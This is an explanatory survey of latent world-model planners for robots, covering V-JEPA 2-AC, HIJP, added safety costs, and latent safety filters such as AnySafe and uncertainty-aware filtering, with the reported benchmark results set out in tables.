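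In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built such a model for robot arms, V-JEPA 2-AC. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent description of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The recordings included the gripper's movements but no rewards or labels showing whether an attempt had succeeded.

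### Searching for actions

The user gives V-JEPA 2-AC a goal by showing it a photograph of the desired outcome. The encoder turns the photograph into a vector z_g, and the planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

$$E(a_{1:T}) = \|P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1$$

Here z_k is the latent state for the current image, s_k is the gripper's position and orientation, and P is the predicted latent state after T actions. The bars mean that the planner adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors, number by number. It searches with the cross-entropy method:

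1. Draw many action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Run the predictor forward on each sequence.
3. Score each sequence by its predicted distance from the goal.
4. Keep the best sequences and move the distribution's mean and spread to match them.
5. Repeat from the first step for a fixed number of rounds, then take the mean as the plan.

The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and searches again.

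An engineer can add a cost in the third step without retraining either network. If c measures how undesirable a latent state is, the score becomes E + w Σ c(z_t), where w is a weight and the sum runs over the predicted states. To enforce a strict constraint instead, the planner could discard every sequence that violates it. It would also have to check the final plan, because averaging surviving sequences that pass a pillar on different sides could produce a plan that hits it.

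Assran and colleagues did not test an added cost of this kind, but they limited each sampled action to a movement of about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data. This limit is easy to specify because actions are in physical units and the average of movements within the limit is also within it.

They tested the planner on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they trained further on the same robot dataset. Each result covers 20 trials.

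| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, even though the longer task includes grasping. The small number of trials may explain some of the difference. For the longer task, the researchers also supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

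Planning each action took 16 seconds with 800 sequences per round, ten rounds and a lookahead of one action, so a pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions needs almost five minutes of planning. A planner that used Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes per action.

The goal photograph also includes requirements that nobody stated. If it shows a glass standing on the table, knocking the glass over increases the distance to the goal. But the score compares only the end of the plan with the photograph, so a plan can pass through the oil in the corridor without penalty if the floor matches the photograph at the end.

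### Safety as a fixed term in the cost

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a planner that searches over actions with a latent world model. Its cost combines an intrinsic cost, which designers write and learning can't change, with a trainable part that estimates future costs. Safety objectives would be fixed terms in the intrinsic cost, so training couldn't overwrite them as it could a rule stored in a network's weights.

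A fixed term in a sum is still a soft constraint. If the term takes the latent state as input, retraining the encoder could change what it measures, even if the formula stays the same. V-JEPA 2-AC, which LeCun co-authored, uses the prediction architecture he proposed but has no safety terms. Its success rates are evidence that this kind of search can control a robot, but they don't test the safety proposal.

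A smaller experiment from the same year did test an added cost. *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that minimises free energy, a quantity from a theory of how brains predict sensory input. Here, free energy is the error in reaching the goal plus a penalty for departing from patterns learned in training. These two terms serve much the same purposes as the goal likelihood and the imitation prior in Deep Imitative Models. The planner searches over the network's internal variables, which the network turns into movements.

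In one study, researchers taught a simulated agent to get past an obstacle, using demonstrations that alternated between a short route and a long one. They then generated 1,000 plans for each of four new goals, and about half of the plans took the short route, as in the demonstrations. When they added a cost for travel time, the share rose to over 90%. They also ran the planner on a humanoid robot, but without this cost.

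Travel time was easy to express as a cost because the network already output the probability of arriving at each time step. The demonstrations also included both routes, so the added cost only had to make the planner favour one familiar behaviour over another. A cost for avoiding oil on the floor would have neither advantage if no output indicated oil and every demonstrator had walked down the middle.

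### Predicting the action instead

Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, remove the search. Their planner, HIJP, has an encoder and a predictor, plus a third network called the inverse model, which takes the current latent state and the goal and outputs an action. To make a plan, HIJP alternates between the two:

$$a_j = h(\hat z_j, z_g), \qquad \hat z_{j+1} = g(\hat z_j, a_j)$$

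The inverse model h outputs an action, the predictor g predicts its result, and h outputs the next action from that predicted result. The predictor also uses up to two earlier states and actions. Each action is a group of five movements, so five rounds produce a plan of 25. The robot carries out the whole plan before taking a new observation.

The training data are recorded trajectories without rewards. The program picks a moment in a recording and uses a later image from the same recording as the goal. The inverse model learns to output the action the robot took at that moment. To train the networks to work together, the program also feeds the predicted action to the predictor and compares the result it predicts with the next recorded image.

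Du and colleagues tested HIJP on four simulated tasks, with 50 episodes at each of four difficulty levels. LeWM is a latent world model that plans with the cross-entropy method. They also ran this search with HIJP's own encoder and predictor on three of the tasks, to separate the effect of the search from that of the networks.

| Task | HIJP | HIJP's networks with search | LeWM | HIJP's speed relative to LeWM |
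|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | 99.5% | not reported | 74.0% | 6.2 times |
| Move a jointed arm to a target pose | 81.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 7.1 times |
| Push a T-shaped block | 69.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 15.0 times |
| Move a cube | 96.5% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 2.8 times |

HIJP succeeded in 86.8% of all episodes, INTACT, the next best planner, in 81.9%, and LeWM in 70.9%. Like HIJP, INTACT works without search. Searching takes 45,000 predictions per plan and HIJP takes five, but a graphics processor evaluates many candidates at once, so HIJP's speedup is much smaller than its reduction in computation.

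The search tries 9,000 sequences but finds worse plans than the inverse model's single guess. One likely reason is that the search exploits errors in the predictor, a problem Janner and colleagues warned about with strong optimisers. The inverse model mostly proposes actions like the recorded ones, for which the predictor is more reliable. The results fit this explanation. The arm's data came from nearly random actions, which cover most of what a search might try, and the search did only six percentage points worse on that task. The block and cube data came from expert policies, and the search did 14.5 and 19 points worse. Those tasks also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

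### Where a cost could enter without a search

HIJP never scores a plan, so it has no total cost to which an engineer could add a new term. Du and colleagues measured success, speed and smoothness under the original goals. The options below are inferred from the algorithm, not from experimental results.

The simplest option is to check the imagined states once the plan is complete. This would take almost no time and could stop the robot from carrying out a bad plan, but it wouldn't supply a better one. Rerunning HIJP wouldn't either, because it produces the same plan for the same image and goal.

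The planner could run a small search for alternatives near the predicted plan by varying its actions at random, running each variation through the predictor and keeping the best one that satisfies the constraint. A hundred variations would need 500 predictions, about 1% of what the full search uses. This would probably find a slightly wider path around the oil but not a different corridor. Assran and colleagues suggest a related approach for V-JEPA 2-AC, in which a trained policy provides the starting point for the search.

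An engineer could also push the actions along the gradient of the cost, but this has the same drawbacks as guidance in Diffuser. Giving the planner an intermediate goal, such as a photograph taken beside the oil, would influence the route without forbidding anything on the way. Finally, the engineer could include a cost in the training loss, but would have to retrain the planner for each new rule, as in SafeVLA.

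All of these options except the intermediate photograph need a function that recognises oil in a latent state. The search planner needs it too, and writing it is the harder part of the problem.

### A constraint in a space nobody designed

In the corridor, the constraint y ≥ 1 applied to the robot's offset in metres. V-JEPA 2-AC describes each image with 360,448 numbers, and none of them is an offset. A distance of 50 in this space has no obvious meaning, so an engineer can't tell how large a safety margin should be or how heavily to weight it against the distance to the goal.

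Researchers usually learn the constraint from labelled images. This is how they build a latent safety filter, which checks a proposed action in the latent space. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents an early version, which later researchers describe as a way to avoid hazards such as spilling the contents of a bag. A filter based on physical geometry, such as AEGIS, has no distance to measure for a spill.

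People first label images as failures or not, and a classifier learns to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure. From these margins, the filter learns a value for the worst moment ahead, as ShieldVLA does. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, give the standard condition, which in latent form is

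$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\right\}$$

where f is the predictor. Suppose a ball is rolling toward a block, and under the hardest braking its margins would be 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Its value is already −0.2, although it hasn't touched anything. The filter lets an action through if the predicted next state has a positive value. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over.

The robot may therefore switch abruptly between its task and the fallback. A control barrier function would correct actions more gradually, but Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the usual latent value functions can't serve as one. One reason is that they are trained only on the fallback policy's actions, so they are inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which the filter has to correct.

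### Changing the constraint with a picture

This kind of filter builds its constraint into the classifier and the value function, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the constraint by showing the robot a picture of what to avoid. For a robot that sweeps a table, the picture might show sweets in a corner that should stay clear.

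AnySafe compares the current latent state with the latent state of the constraint image. Similarity between the raw latent vectors was a poor guide to danger, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another network, the projector, to map them to vectors whose similarity reflects physical closeness. They trained it on labelled positions of the car or of the objects on the table. The value function takes the constraint image as an extra input, and during training any image from the world model's dataset could serve as the constraint.

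Agrawal and colleagues use conformal calibration to set the threshold for what counts as too similar. This method uses held-out examples to choose a value that should catch a stated share of failures. The user can recalibrate the threshold later without retraining the filter.

AnySafe reports tests on a simulated car that had to stay out of a circle with a half-metre radius. The first two columns below are based on reading "positive" in the paper's results as "safe", the only plausible reading given the size of the circle. The last column covers 250 runs in which the fallback policy drove from a safe start.

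| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position, one fixed constraint | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| True position, any constraint | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Latent state, one fixed constraint | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |

AnySafe kept the car safe about as often as a latent filter trained for a single constraint, but it accepted unsafe states twice as often. Without the projector, AnySafe missed almost half of the unsafe states. The calibration is guaranteed to catch a share of failures, but this guarantee applies to the similarity measure, not to the learned value function. The car entered the forbidden circle in 7.6% of the runs that began where a perfect filter would have kept it out.

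Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a real arm by replaying 30 sweeping movements that headed for forbidden regions, each with a different constraint picture. Objects came too close in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. They also compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for one region of the table. When the picture showed a region between two of these, only AnySafe recognised the danger.

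AnySafe can take a new constraint without retraining, but only if the projector has been trained to compare that kind of constraint. The projector was trained on position labels, so a picture of sweets in a corner works, but a picture of a cracked egg would need a projector trained to detect cracks. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the constraint picture resembles images from the world model's training.

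### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

A world model's encoder learns to keep the information that helps the model predict. Assran and colleagues consider this a strength, because the model can ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. But a safety rule may concern something that the encoder has dropped.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a planner that steered a ball to a goal in a simulated maze with one randomly placed block. The encoder received the ball's position and speed, along with camera images that showed the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The encoder gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states, and a safety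 filter that used these states did not distinguish between the scenes in any pair.

If a safe state and an unsafe state had exactly the same latent representation, no classifier could tell them apart, because a function gives the same output for the same input. This limit applies to both safety filters and fixed cost terms of the kind LeCun proposed, so a planner could still hit blocks even with a perfectly written penalty for hitting them.

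Mootz and colleagues compared this filter with two others. One used a world model that they had also trained to predict the safety labels. The other used a separate encoder trained on those labels and left the world model unchanged. They calibrated all three filters to accept 2% of hazardous actions.

| What the filter reads | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
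|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | all | none | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent state | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filter on the world model's latent state accepted close to the promised 2% of all hazards, but 15.3% of those that the block caused. Most hazards involved walls, which never move, so the filter's good performance on walls hid its failure on the block. It also rejected many safe pushes and stopped the ball short of 61% of the goals it could have reached. As with SafeVLA's robot, nothing showed whether the goal was out of reach when the ball stopped.

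The separate encoder removed most of the contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. However, the comparison covers only one maze and one world model, and the 2% guarantee applies only to random actions like those in the recorded data, while a planner chooses different ones. Even so, the scene pairs are strong evidence that a filter can need its own encoding of the camera image.

### When the predictions are wrong

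Even if the latent state includes the hazard, the predictor may be wrong about an action's effects. The value function learns from imagined trajectories, so the predictor's errors carry over into it. UNISafe, an earlier filter, uses several predictors and treats a state as unsafe when their predictions differ widely, much as robust imitative planning does with its driving networks.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) instead adjusts how cautious the filter is based on recent prediction errors. After each action, the robot can compare the predicted latent state with the one it reached. The filter uses these errors to compute a set of latent states that the next action might lead to, and scores the action by the lowest value in that set. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.15. If recent predictions were poor, the set may be large enough to include a state with a value of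 −0.05, and the filter rejects the action. If they were accurate, the lowest value might be 0.08, and the filter allows the action.

This correction depends on errors showing up in the latent space. In the maze, the encoder left the block out of both the predicted and observed states, so the two could agree closely until the ball hit the block.
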